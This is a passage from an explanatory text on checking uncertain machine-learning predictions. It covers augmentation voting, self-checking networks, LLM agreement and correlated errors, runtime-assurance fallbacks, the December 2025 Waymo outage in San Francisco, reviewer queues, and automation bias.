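Averaging assumes that the model's average prediction over the altered copies is close to its prediction on the clean image. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that this assumption fails systematically on small images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells, and that averaging can then make classification worse. A user should test any set of alterations on labelled images before relying on it.

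### What a 3-to-2 vote is worth

Suppose a forest-camera model has to decide between a fox and a dog, and it labels five altered copies of a weak image, three as "fox" and two as "dog". Assume each label is right 72.5% of the time, about the same as weak predictions in the shared example. Even if the five labels were independent, two "fox" labels would cancel the two "dog" labels, and the 3-to-2 majority would be right 72.5% of the time, no better than a single label.

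The votes are not independent, because all five copies come from the same image and go through the same model. We can represent this simply by dividing weak images into two kinds. Each copy is right 90% of the time on the three quarters of images that are clear, but only 20% of the time on the quarter that are misleading, perhaps because a branch hides the fox's tail. The average is still 72.5%, but the user cannot tell which kind of image this is.

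There are ten ways for five copies to split 3 to 2, so the chances of each outcome are:

majority right: 0.75 × 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 0.25 × 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.067

majority wrong: 0.75 × 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ + 0.25 × 10 × 0.2² × 0.8³ = 0.057

The majority is therefore right in 0.067 / (0.067 + 0.057), or 54%, of such votes. The same calculation for the other splits gives:

| Vote | Majority right if votes are independent | Majority right in the two-kinds model |
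|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 72.5% | 54% |
| 4 to 1 | 95% | 71% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 84% |

A 3-to-2 vote should make the user less confident than before, because splits are much more common on misleading images. A split raises the chance that the image is misleading from one in four to about one in two. Even after a unanimous vote, the chance of error is 16%, compared with less than 1% if the votes were independent.

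Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to convert correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of votes and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. In the two-kinds model φ is 0.46, so five copies are equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes. Adding more copies helps little, because the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.2.

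### SelfChecker and the layers of a network

A neural network sometimes reaches the right answer in an inner layer and then changes it to a wrong one by the last. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, built a tool called SelfChecker to exploit this. It works as follows:

1. For each layer and each class, SelfChecker estimates how the layer's outputs are distributed over the training images of that class.
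2. On separate labelled images, it searches for the combination of layers that best reveals errors, with a different combination for each predicted class.
3. For a live input, it finds the class that best fits the output of each chosen layer. If at least half of these classes differ from the network's prediction, it prepares an alarm.
4. A weighted vote among another set of layers produces a replacement label. SelfChecker cancels the alarm if this label matches the original prediction.

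Across ten combinations of network and image set, SelfChecker raised alarms on an average of 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones, taking about 35 milliseconds per image. An alarm was thus about 30 times as likely on a wrong prediction as on a correct one, which is a very good ratio. However, the networks were small, and users need access to the model's internals and training data.

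The replacement labels were much less useful. They raised accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points on datasets with ten classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points on a dataset with 100. On CIFAR-10, for example, SelfChecker caught about 410 of one network's 790 errors, with about 60 false alarms, but the replacement labels increased the number of correct answers only from 9,208 to 9,211. Every false alarm replaces a correct label with a wrong one, so SelfChecker must have corrected only about 60 of the 410 errors it caught.

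The method is also better at confirming doubt than removing it. Suppose SelfChecker had its average rates in the shared example and its alarms were independent of the first flag. An alarm would then raise a weak prediction's chance of error from 27% to 92%, but the absence of an alarm would lower it only to 13%.

A later version, SelfChecker++, repairs the input instead of having the layers vote. After an alarm, an image generator trained on the model's training data searches for a similar image that fits those data, and the model classifies that image instead. The check takes 68 to 259 milliseconds. On mixtures of ordinary images and images altered to fool the model, average accuracy was 69.57%, compared with 51.20% for the original SelfChecker and 48.68% with no repair.

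The repair worked best when SelfChecker++ applied it only after an alarm. When Xiao and colleagues rebuilt every image instead, average accuracy was 55.27%, which was better than with no repair. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy was only 25% to 29%, compared with 45% to 54% for the unrepaired model. They attribute this loss to the rebuilt images lacking details that the model relied on.

### Replacing an input with a similar one

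Input reflection can replace a model's prediction with the label of a similar training image. In *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained an extra network to measure how far an input is from the nearest training image. If the distance is small, the system keeps the model's prediction. If it is very large, the system warns a person. In between, a second extra network finds the most similar training image, and the system uses that image's label.

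This treatment of distant inputs is sensible, since the training set may contain no correct label for them. Accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and altered images reportedly rose by 30.78 percentage points to 80.09%, but the starting accuracy of about 49% was low by design, because the experimenters had set the strength of each alteration by finding where the original model began to fail. Simply retraining the model with blurred images added to its training data gave 79.71%. Reflection is therefore mainly of interest to users who have the training data but cannot retrain the model.

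### DEM and certified outputs

Aviation regulators set limits on how often a system may fail, and nobody has shown that a whole neural network meets the strictest of them. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) proposes certifying individual outputs instead. The method makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of an input and counts how many keep the original label. It certifies the output if the count is above a threshold for that class, and otherwise sends the case for further analysis, for example by a human expert. A second version uses two thresholds and can send the expert only the cases that fall between them.

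The check took less than 0.003 seconds per image on a laptop. Its accuracy varied greatly between classes. On one network, DEM certified 99% of genuine frog images and caught 99% of attacked images that the network classified as frogs. For cats, it caught 91% of the attacked images but certified only 51% of the genuine ones, so an expert would have to look at about half of the genuine cat images.

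Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their overall results do not meet aerospace certification standards. For the most serious failures, the guidance they cite allows a probability of one in a billion per operating hour, but DEM missed at least 1% of attacked images in every class. They also removed every image that the network misclassified without an attack, so the test does not show how DEM would handle ordinary errors.

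### Asking a language model again

A language model's output is usually somewhat random, so a system can ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this majority vote as combining "multiple independent predictions". That assumption of independence fails when the predictions come from copies of an image.

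Free text raises a further problem, because two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning. Semantic entropy measures agreement after grouping the answers by meaning. Another model, or the same one, compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. The score is then

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model reads a drug dose ten times. Seven answers mean 125 micrograms, although some give it as "0.125 mg" or "125 mcg", two mean 25 micrograms and one means 12.5. If all ten are worded differently, entropy by wording is at its maximum of 2.30, but entropy by meaning is only 0.80. If all ten meant the same dose, it would be 0.

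Asking the model the same question repeatedly can expose answers that it makes up differently each time, but not a mistake that it repeats. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how common repeated mistakes are, using 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Each model answered every question 50 times. On difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For a smaller model told to reason step by step, the corresponding error rate was 28%.

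Today's models make far fewer mistakes on such questions than these models did, but agreement may still be a weak signal. A smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7 from 2026, also found that the strongest model was overconfident. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from their positions. Changing the order or wording between attempts is therefore a better test than repeating the same question.

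### Checking against a source or a tool

A check is much stronger when the answer has to match something outside the model. If software reads an invoice, a few lines of code can add up the items and the tax and compare the result with the total. A misread total would pass only if another misread figure happened to cancel the error. Code can also run tests on a generated program, or compare a quoted sentence with the document it supposedly came from.

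These checks can miss errors. Checking the sum cannot reveal a misspelt supplier name, and a sentence can match its source even if the source is out of date. The comparison is also less reliable when a second language model judges whether a passage supports a claim, because that model can misread the passage too.

When no source is available, logic can still expose some errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this can be detected without knowing the right answer. But the check cannot detect the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

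### Passing the case to a stronger model

In a model cascade, a small model answers first and the system passes doubtful questions to a larger one. This can save a lot of money if the small model handles most of the traffic. As a way to remove errors it has a ceiling, because the final answer always comes from one of the models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states it as

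highest possible accuracy = 1 − β

where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The same ceiling applies to majority votes and to routers, which choose one model for each question in advance.

Chen tested 67 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 among the strongest. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2%. Newer models will have changed this figure, but a user can measure it for any set of models with one batch of questions that have known answers.

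Getting close to the ceiling is hard in practice. In a separate test with 15 models on a mixture of subjects, the best single model answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7%. Four routers gained almost none of the 4.4-point difference. One of them, itself a language model, sent every question to the best single model. In Ding's experiments, always using the middle-sized model was better than a cascade that used agreement to decide when to pass a question on.

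### Shared blind spots

The main objection to machine checks is that a checker trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes as the model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The paper recommends using better models or checking answers against legal sources rather than relying on consensus.

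Kohli found the same problem when nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together.

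Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the share of cases on which two models are both wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose a second model checks the 1,300 weak predictions in the shared example and is right on 80% of those cases. Each case has two possible answers, and the system clears a case when the two models agree.

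| Correlation of errors | Cases cleared | Wrong among cleared | Share wrong | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | 70 | 8.4% | 470 |
| 0.39 | 1,010 | 160 | 16% | 290 |

The second model is equally accurate in both rows. With correlated errors, it clears more cases and leaves less work for people, but it also lets through more than twice as many errors. An operator who tracked only the workload would think it was the better checker.

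The usual way to avoid shared errors is to choose a checker that fails for different reasons. Using a model from another company is the easiest option, but it may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using a simple probe to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a user should count how often a particular pair erred together on past cases instead of assuming that models from different companies make different errors.

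Better models may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

A different sensor or an external record provides more convincing independent evidence. A thermal camera is unaffected by the glare that hides a fox in an ordinary photograph. In the medication example, the pharmacy's entry of 125 micrograms was 18 times as likely if the true dose was 125 micrograms as if it was 25. That is far stronger evidence than another reading of the smudged page could provide. But the entry would add little evidence if a pharmacy clerk had copied the dose from the same page.

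### When a machine check can end the matter

The cost rule for deferral also applies after a machine check, but with the error rate among the cases the check cleared. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the system can use cleared predictions when fewer than 10% of them are wrong. The independent checker in the table meets that limit, with an error rate of 8.4%, but the correlated one does not. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the limit is 5% and neither checker meets it.

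The user has to measure the error rate among cleared cases on weak cases with known answers, because a checker's overall accuracy mostly reflects easy cases. A strict limit requires a large sample. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the user needs about 300 cleared cases with no errors.

A matching invoice total or a separately made record can often meet such a limit. Agreement among the model's answers to altered copies of the input, or among its repeated answers to the same input, usually cannot. That kind of agreement should settle a case only where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as a wrong tag on one of many wildlife photographs.

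A person still needs to review the case when the copies disagree or the checks conflict and no outside evidence can settle it. A person also needs to review inputs unlike those the user measured the error rate on, because the right answer may be a class that neither the model nor its checker includes. The system should send its check results with the case so that the reviewer can start from the conflicting evidence. If no reviewer can respond before the system has to act, it needs a fallback.

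## Taking a safe action when nobody can inspect in time

A fallback is a simpler, safer action chosen in advance. A car can brake, a drone can hover and a robot arm can lower its load. Fallbacks are easiest to justify in moving machines, which have to act whether or not anyone has checked the prediction. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 450 metres in the 30 seconds that a quick human review might take.

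A system with no fallback acts on the weak prediction by default. Designers who choose a fallback beforehand can test it on a track and in bad weather. A well-designed fallback still works if the machine loses contact with its operators.

In the shared example, 950 of the 1,300 weak marks fall on correct predictions, so the fallback must be acceptable even though it will be unnecessary most of the time. Chow's rule applies here, with the harm done by the fallback in place of the cost of a review. Since 27% of these marks fall on wrong predictions, the fallback is worthwhile if it does less than 27% as much harm as acting on a wrong prediction. Slowing down slightly will usually meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a busy motorway may not.

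### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody has proved safe. It pairs this capable controller, which may be a neural network, with a trusted one that performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to analyse fully. A monitor switches between the two based on the machine's state. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could test new control software on a running system.

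To set the switching rule, engineers first list the unsafe states, such as a collision. They then work out the recoverable states, which are those from which the trusted controller can still avoid every unsafe one. A car two metres from a wall at full speed has not hit anything yet, but it is no longer recoverable. So the monitor has to act earlier, and at each check it applies this rule:

keep the capable controller only if the machine will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever that controller does

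Otherwise the trusted controller takes over. Because the rule allows for anything the capable controller might do, the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the trusted controller. Control should return to the capable controller only when the machine is well inside the recoverable states, or it could switch back and forth between the two controllers.

A learned perception model complicates this, because the monitor may rely on the model's output to determine the machine's state. Suppose the model labels an object in the road as a plastic bag. A monitor that accepts the label will let the car drive on. If a flag marks the label as weak, the monitor can treat the object as solid, the worst plausible alternative, until later frames show what it is. When the monitor must switch then depends on the car's speed and its distance from the object. If the flag misses an error, the monitor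 will still act on the wrong label unless it has another source of information, such as radar.

The guarantee also holds only while its assumptions are true. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical systems, lists sensor drift, out-of-date state estimates and insufficient braking power among the faults that can undermine the guarantee. The survey also warns that backup components may share software, calibration or a power supply with the parts they are meant to replace.

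### The time budget in a braking case

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second when the flag marks the "plastic bag" label as weak, and the object is 60 metres ahead. The trusted controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the car should stop at least 3 metres short. The time left before braking must begin is

time left = (distance − margin − speed² / (2 × braking)) / speed − brake delay

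= (60 − 3 − 22.5) / 15 − 0.3 = 2.0 seconds

Two seconds is far too short for a remote reviewer, but a camera taking ten frames a second will supply 20 more views of the object, each from closer up. The car can also run dozens of fast machine checks like those in the previous section. If none of these settles the question in that time, the car has to brake.

The budget changes quickly with conditions:

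| Speed and road | Braking (m/s²) | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, dry | 5 | 2.0 seconds |
| 15 m/s, wet | 3 | 1.0 second |
| 20 m/s, dry | 5 | 0.55 seconds |
| 25 m/s, dry | 5 | none |

At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car needs 73 metres to stop, so a flag at 60 metres comes too late for any fallback. The car should drive more slowly wherever the model cannot make a reliable prediction from further away.

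A gentle first response can allow more time before a stronger one is needed. If the car slows at 2 metres per second squared for one second as soon as the flag appears, the total time before it must brake hard rises from 2.0 to about 2.7 seconds. If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, the passengers may hardly notice the slowing.

### Minimal-risk stops in automated driving

For a driverless car, the fallback usually ends in a minimal-risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The term comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE defines the levels of driving automation. A level 4 system has to reach this condition without a person's help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it reaches its limits.

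The definition includes little about how safe the stop has to be. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has been pushing for four years to add a minimum standard. He argues that a car belongs in level 4 if it keeps moving safely, or reaches a minimal-risk condition, while waiting for remote help. A car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

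The first global rules for fully automated driving leave a similar question open. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted them in June 2026. They require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems, monitor performance after deployment, and show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says that if a system depends on a person to take over and that person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". But SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the draft, pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report a stop in an unsafe place, and that the draft did not define such a stop.

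*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping can itself be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something. A walking robot that cuts power to its legs will fall over. The survey concludes that no response is safe in every situation and that the right one depends on the task.

### The San Francisco outage of 20 December 2025

A stop that is safe for one car can do harm when hundreds of cars make it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

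Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. In some cases, the car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the reply. The assistant gives advice but does not drive the car. This combines a fallback (waiting) with deferral, and it works well as long as replies come quickly.

Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and then a backlog, and some waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

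Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. Some signals were dark by noon, but the company says its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 PM, when requests rose well above usual. It suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

The cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and staff or first responders had to move the car in the rest. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of dark signals. Some later accounts also mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

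The consequences were serious in a few cases. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo car blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a public transport vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of call time on hold.

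The agency found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says this is an undercount, because staff put emergency work before record-keeping. Reports peaked between 6 PM and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service, a step that stops new rides but does not remove cars that are already stuck.

### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's remedy

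Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

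The city's records give some support to the point about timing. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car near the burning substation at about 2:20 PM, and dispatchers began calling the hotline around 3 PM. The blocked fire engine was an early warning, more than three hours before the suspension, though one incident does not prove that a general backlog had begun.

In its filing, Waymo blamed the number of requests to its remote assistants. Some experts had at first suspected that the outage had cut the cars' connection to those assistants. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith had raised the possibility that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Some stuck cars were also blocking other Waymo cars, so assistants may have needed to free them in a particular order.

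Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. This seems sensible because one decision about the region replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. It also means cars will cross more dark signals without a human check. The 7,000 crossings suggest that this is usually safe, but they don't show how often the remote assistants had prevented a mistake.

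At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also created a system for prioritizing urgent problems. According to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or how long stuck cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot work out how large a surge the company could now handle.

### Later rules and later incidents

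California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require data on immobilised vehicles, and let the state limit fleet sizes. They partly carry out an earlier state law, so they were not purely a response to the outage.

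The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). Three days later, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor cited reports that manual overrides for emergency workers "did not work as designed". He asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies. Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

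In November a storm produced another surge with a common cause. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets. California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways that same week, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to encounters with construction zones, not stalled cars.

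### Reviewer queues in the shared example

A backlog can form in any system that defers weak predictions, even one with no moving parts. Suppose the 1,300 weak cases in the shared example arrive over ten hours, or 130 an hour, and each takes 30 seconds to review. That is 65 minutes of work per hour, so two reviewers would be busy 54% of the time.

They look underused, but some cases already have to wait because arrivals bunch together. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely around 30 seconds, queueing theory gives, for two reviewers,

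average wait = review time × u² / (1 − u²)

where u is the share of the time that the reviewers are busy.

| Weak cases per hour | Reviewers busy | Average wait | Cases that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 54% | 12 seconds | 15% |
| 200 | 83% | 68 seconds | 54% |
| 228 | 95% | 4.6 minutes | 84% |
| 260 | all the time | keeps growing | nearly all |

The wait rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the number of flags grows. Reviewers who are free nearly half the time still can't handle twice the work. Two reviewers can handle 240 cases an hour. If a shared cause doubles the number of flags to 260 an hour, they fall behind by 20 cases every hour. After three hours, 60 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait about 15 minutes. Even if the surge then ends, the reviewers need another half hour or so to clear the backlog.

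A third reviewer would raise capacity to 360 cases an hour, enough if requests doubled but not if they tripled. In a moving fleet, a car waiting for an answer may also block others, which then send their own requests and lengthen the queue.

If flags arise independently, the hourly count will typically vary by about 11 either side of 130, so a surge to 260 almost certainly has a common cause. An alarm set at more than 36 flags in ten minutes would go off by chance about once every ten days, but would usually detect a doubling within the first ten minutes.

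Somebody should then look for the cause instead of working through the cases one by one. If a dirty lens produced the extra flags, the only decision needed is to clean it. Reviewers should also recheck the 27% error rate on a small sample of the new cases. Most of the predictions at dark traffic lights seem to have been right, but the same may not be true of flooded streets.

### Deferring to busy or tired reviewers

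Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* by Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) adds the cost of making the queue longer. The system should defer a language model's answer when

r × cost of an error > cost of review + expected extra cost of delay

where r is again the chance that the answer is wrong. As the backlog grows, so does the term for delay, and the system defers only the more doubtful answers.

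To apply a simplified version to the shared example, suppose an error costs 20 times as much as a review, and each case already in the queue adds a delay cost of 0.2 reviews. With an empty queue, a prediction goes to a reviewer if its chance of being wrong is above 5%, as before. That threshold rises to 15% with ten cases waiting and 27% with 22, at which point weak predictions no longer go to a reviewer. In the surge above, the backlog would reach 22 cases after just over an hour.

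Saketos and colleagues also deal with a system whose error rates are unknown at the start. It receives the right answer only for the cases it defers, once a reviewer has finished with them. If its predictions happen to be right in a few early reviews, the system may stop deferring that kind of case and never get the answers that would correct its estimate. Their algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the error rate at each level of confidence, and defers more until enough reviews have come in. In a test on medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when reviewers cleared every case before the next arrived, but was essential when they were slower. The method assumes that reviewers are always right.

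Tired reviewers can make mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. The paper's system, FALCON, uses the image and the number of cases the person has handled to decide whether the person or the model takes the next one. It was more accurate than four other learning-to-defer methods at every level of coverage on four sets of images.

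These tests used simulated reviewers, whose accuracy rose during a short warm-up and then fell along a curve based on fatigue research. On one set of photographs in 100 classes, their accuracy started between 70% and 90% and could fall towards 40% to 50%, while the model was right 65% of the time. Under those assumptions, the model is bound to become the better choice late in a shift. The simulated reviewers did not recover within a session, so the tests can't measure how much a break would help. An operator would need to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift.

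In the shared example, fatigue would matter roughly when it pushed a reviewer's accuracy on weak predictions below 78%. With an error cost of 20, the earlier rule for imperfect reviewers would then no longer send those predictions to that person. On a normal day, each of the two reviewers spends about five and a half hours reviewing. If the number of flags doubles, they have no time for breaks, so they are likely to be most tired when the queues are longest.

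### What to settle beforehand

Each kind of weak case needs a deadline, the last moment when an answer can still change the outcome. For the car and the plastic bag, it is two seconds after the flag. For a scanned invoice, it may be the day the payment is due. Once the deadline has passed and the system has taken the default action, it should remove the case from the queue so that reviewers don't spend time on it.

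The default action is what the system does if nobody responds in time. Designers should consider what is lost by taking this action when the prediction was right, and what would happen if every unit took it at once. A car that cannot continue might pull over before stopping, and a document system can leave a field blank. Where errors do little harm, as in sorting wildlife photographs, the default can be to accept the prediction.

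Reviewers should first take cases in which somebody is in danger, then those that are holding up others. Among the rest, they can start with those that offer the largest expected saving per minute of review, provided they can finish before the deadline. Taking cases in order of arrival is simpler, but it can leave an ambulance waiting behind routine confirmations. Emergency services also need a line that ordinary requests cannot fill.

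The rule for surges should state what sets off the alarm, who may then change the default, and when that person must suspend the service. Koopman suggested mock disaster drills with city officials, which would test the rule before a real emergency. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's fleet, since a plan that works for 100 cars may fail with 1,000.

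## Checking strong predictions as well

In the shared example, 150 of the 8,700 strong predictions are wrong. If reviewers corrected every error among the weak predictions, those 150 would be the only errors left, and reviewers would see nothing on the screen to distinguish them from the correct ones.

A flag can also make such errors harder to find. Suppose that, without a flag, staff skim all 10,000 predictions and notice 200 of the 500 errors. With the flag, they study only the 1,300 weak predictions and notice 90% of the 350 errors there, or 315, which is still an improvement. But if the weak predictions included only 200 of the errors, staff would notice 180, fewer than without the flag. They would probably not realise this, because they would not see the errors among the strong predictions.

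### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not checking when it is silent. A reviewer who inspects a prediction flagged as weak is complying with the flag, and one who uses a strong prediction without checking it is relying on the flag.

In theory, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are right, which is 27% for the weak marks in the example. Reliance should depend only on how often the absence of an alarm is right, which is 98.3%. False alarms would then make people slower to respond to alarms, and misses would make them check more when there is no alarm.

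*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. Some had no help, and others heard a spoken alert. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials. A higher detection score, d′, means participants were better at telling failures from normal trials.

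| Alert | Failures announced | False alarms | Response time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Both imperfect alerts were right in 48 of the 80 trials, but the one prone to false alarms hurt performance more. Students who used it were slower and less accurate than those with no alert. The alert prone to misses did not reduce compliance. The few times it sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect alert.

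False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory did not predict. The alert prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alert was silent. Yet they performed worse with the joystick in those periods than students with the perfect alert, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had seen a similar shift in 2005 when they tracked the eye movements of people flying simulated drones (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*).

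### The cry-wolf effect

People may respond slowly, or not at all, to alarms that are often false, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that false alarms are so common in safety work because designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event. In the shared example, 73% of weak marks fall on correct predictions, a higher share of false alarms than the 44% in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

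The effect limits the most obvious way to reduce strong errors, which is to flag more predictions. Suppose a lower threshold raised the share of errors flagged from 70% to 90%, but also raised the share of correct predictions flagged from 10% to 30%. The number of strong errors would fall from 150 to 50, but reviewers would have 3,300 weak predictions to check each day instead of 1,300. Only 14% of those 3,300 would be wrong, and reviewers would have more reason to rush.

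The alerts in the 2006 experiment each made only one kind of error. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, describes a 2012 experiment in which 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images with the help of red ("threat") and green ("no threat") cues, either of which could be wrong. Making the green cues more accurate did not change how far students followed the red ones. But students relied on the green cues when the red ones were right 95% of the time and showed no sign of doing so when the red ones were right 75% of the time, although the green cues were equally accurate in both cases.

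Evidence from driving is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about as often at different false-alarm rates. In one earlier study, false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

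The students in the 2006 experiment knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had been right. With that help, which few users of a live model have, students whose alert was prone to misses overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed. A user of strong predictions gets no such feedback, and only about one in 58 of those predictions is wrong. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring a system too little to notice its failures, and reports that it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. A good flag may therefore lead people to stop checking strong predictions.

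### Automation bias when an answer is on the screen

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output) can lead people to overlook a problem that a system fails to flag or to act on its incorrect advice. A strong but wrong prediction can lead to both mistakes, because it gives incorrect advice without a warning.

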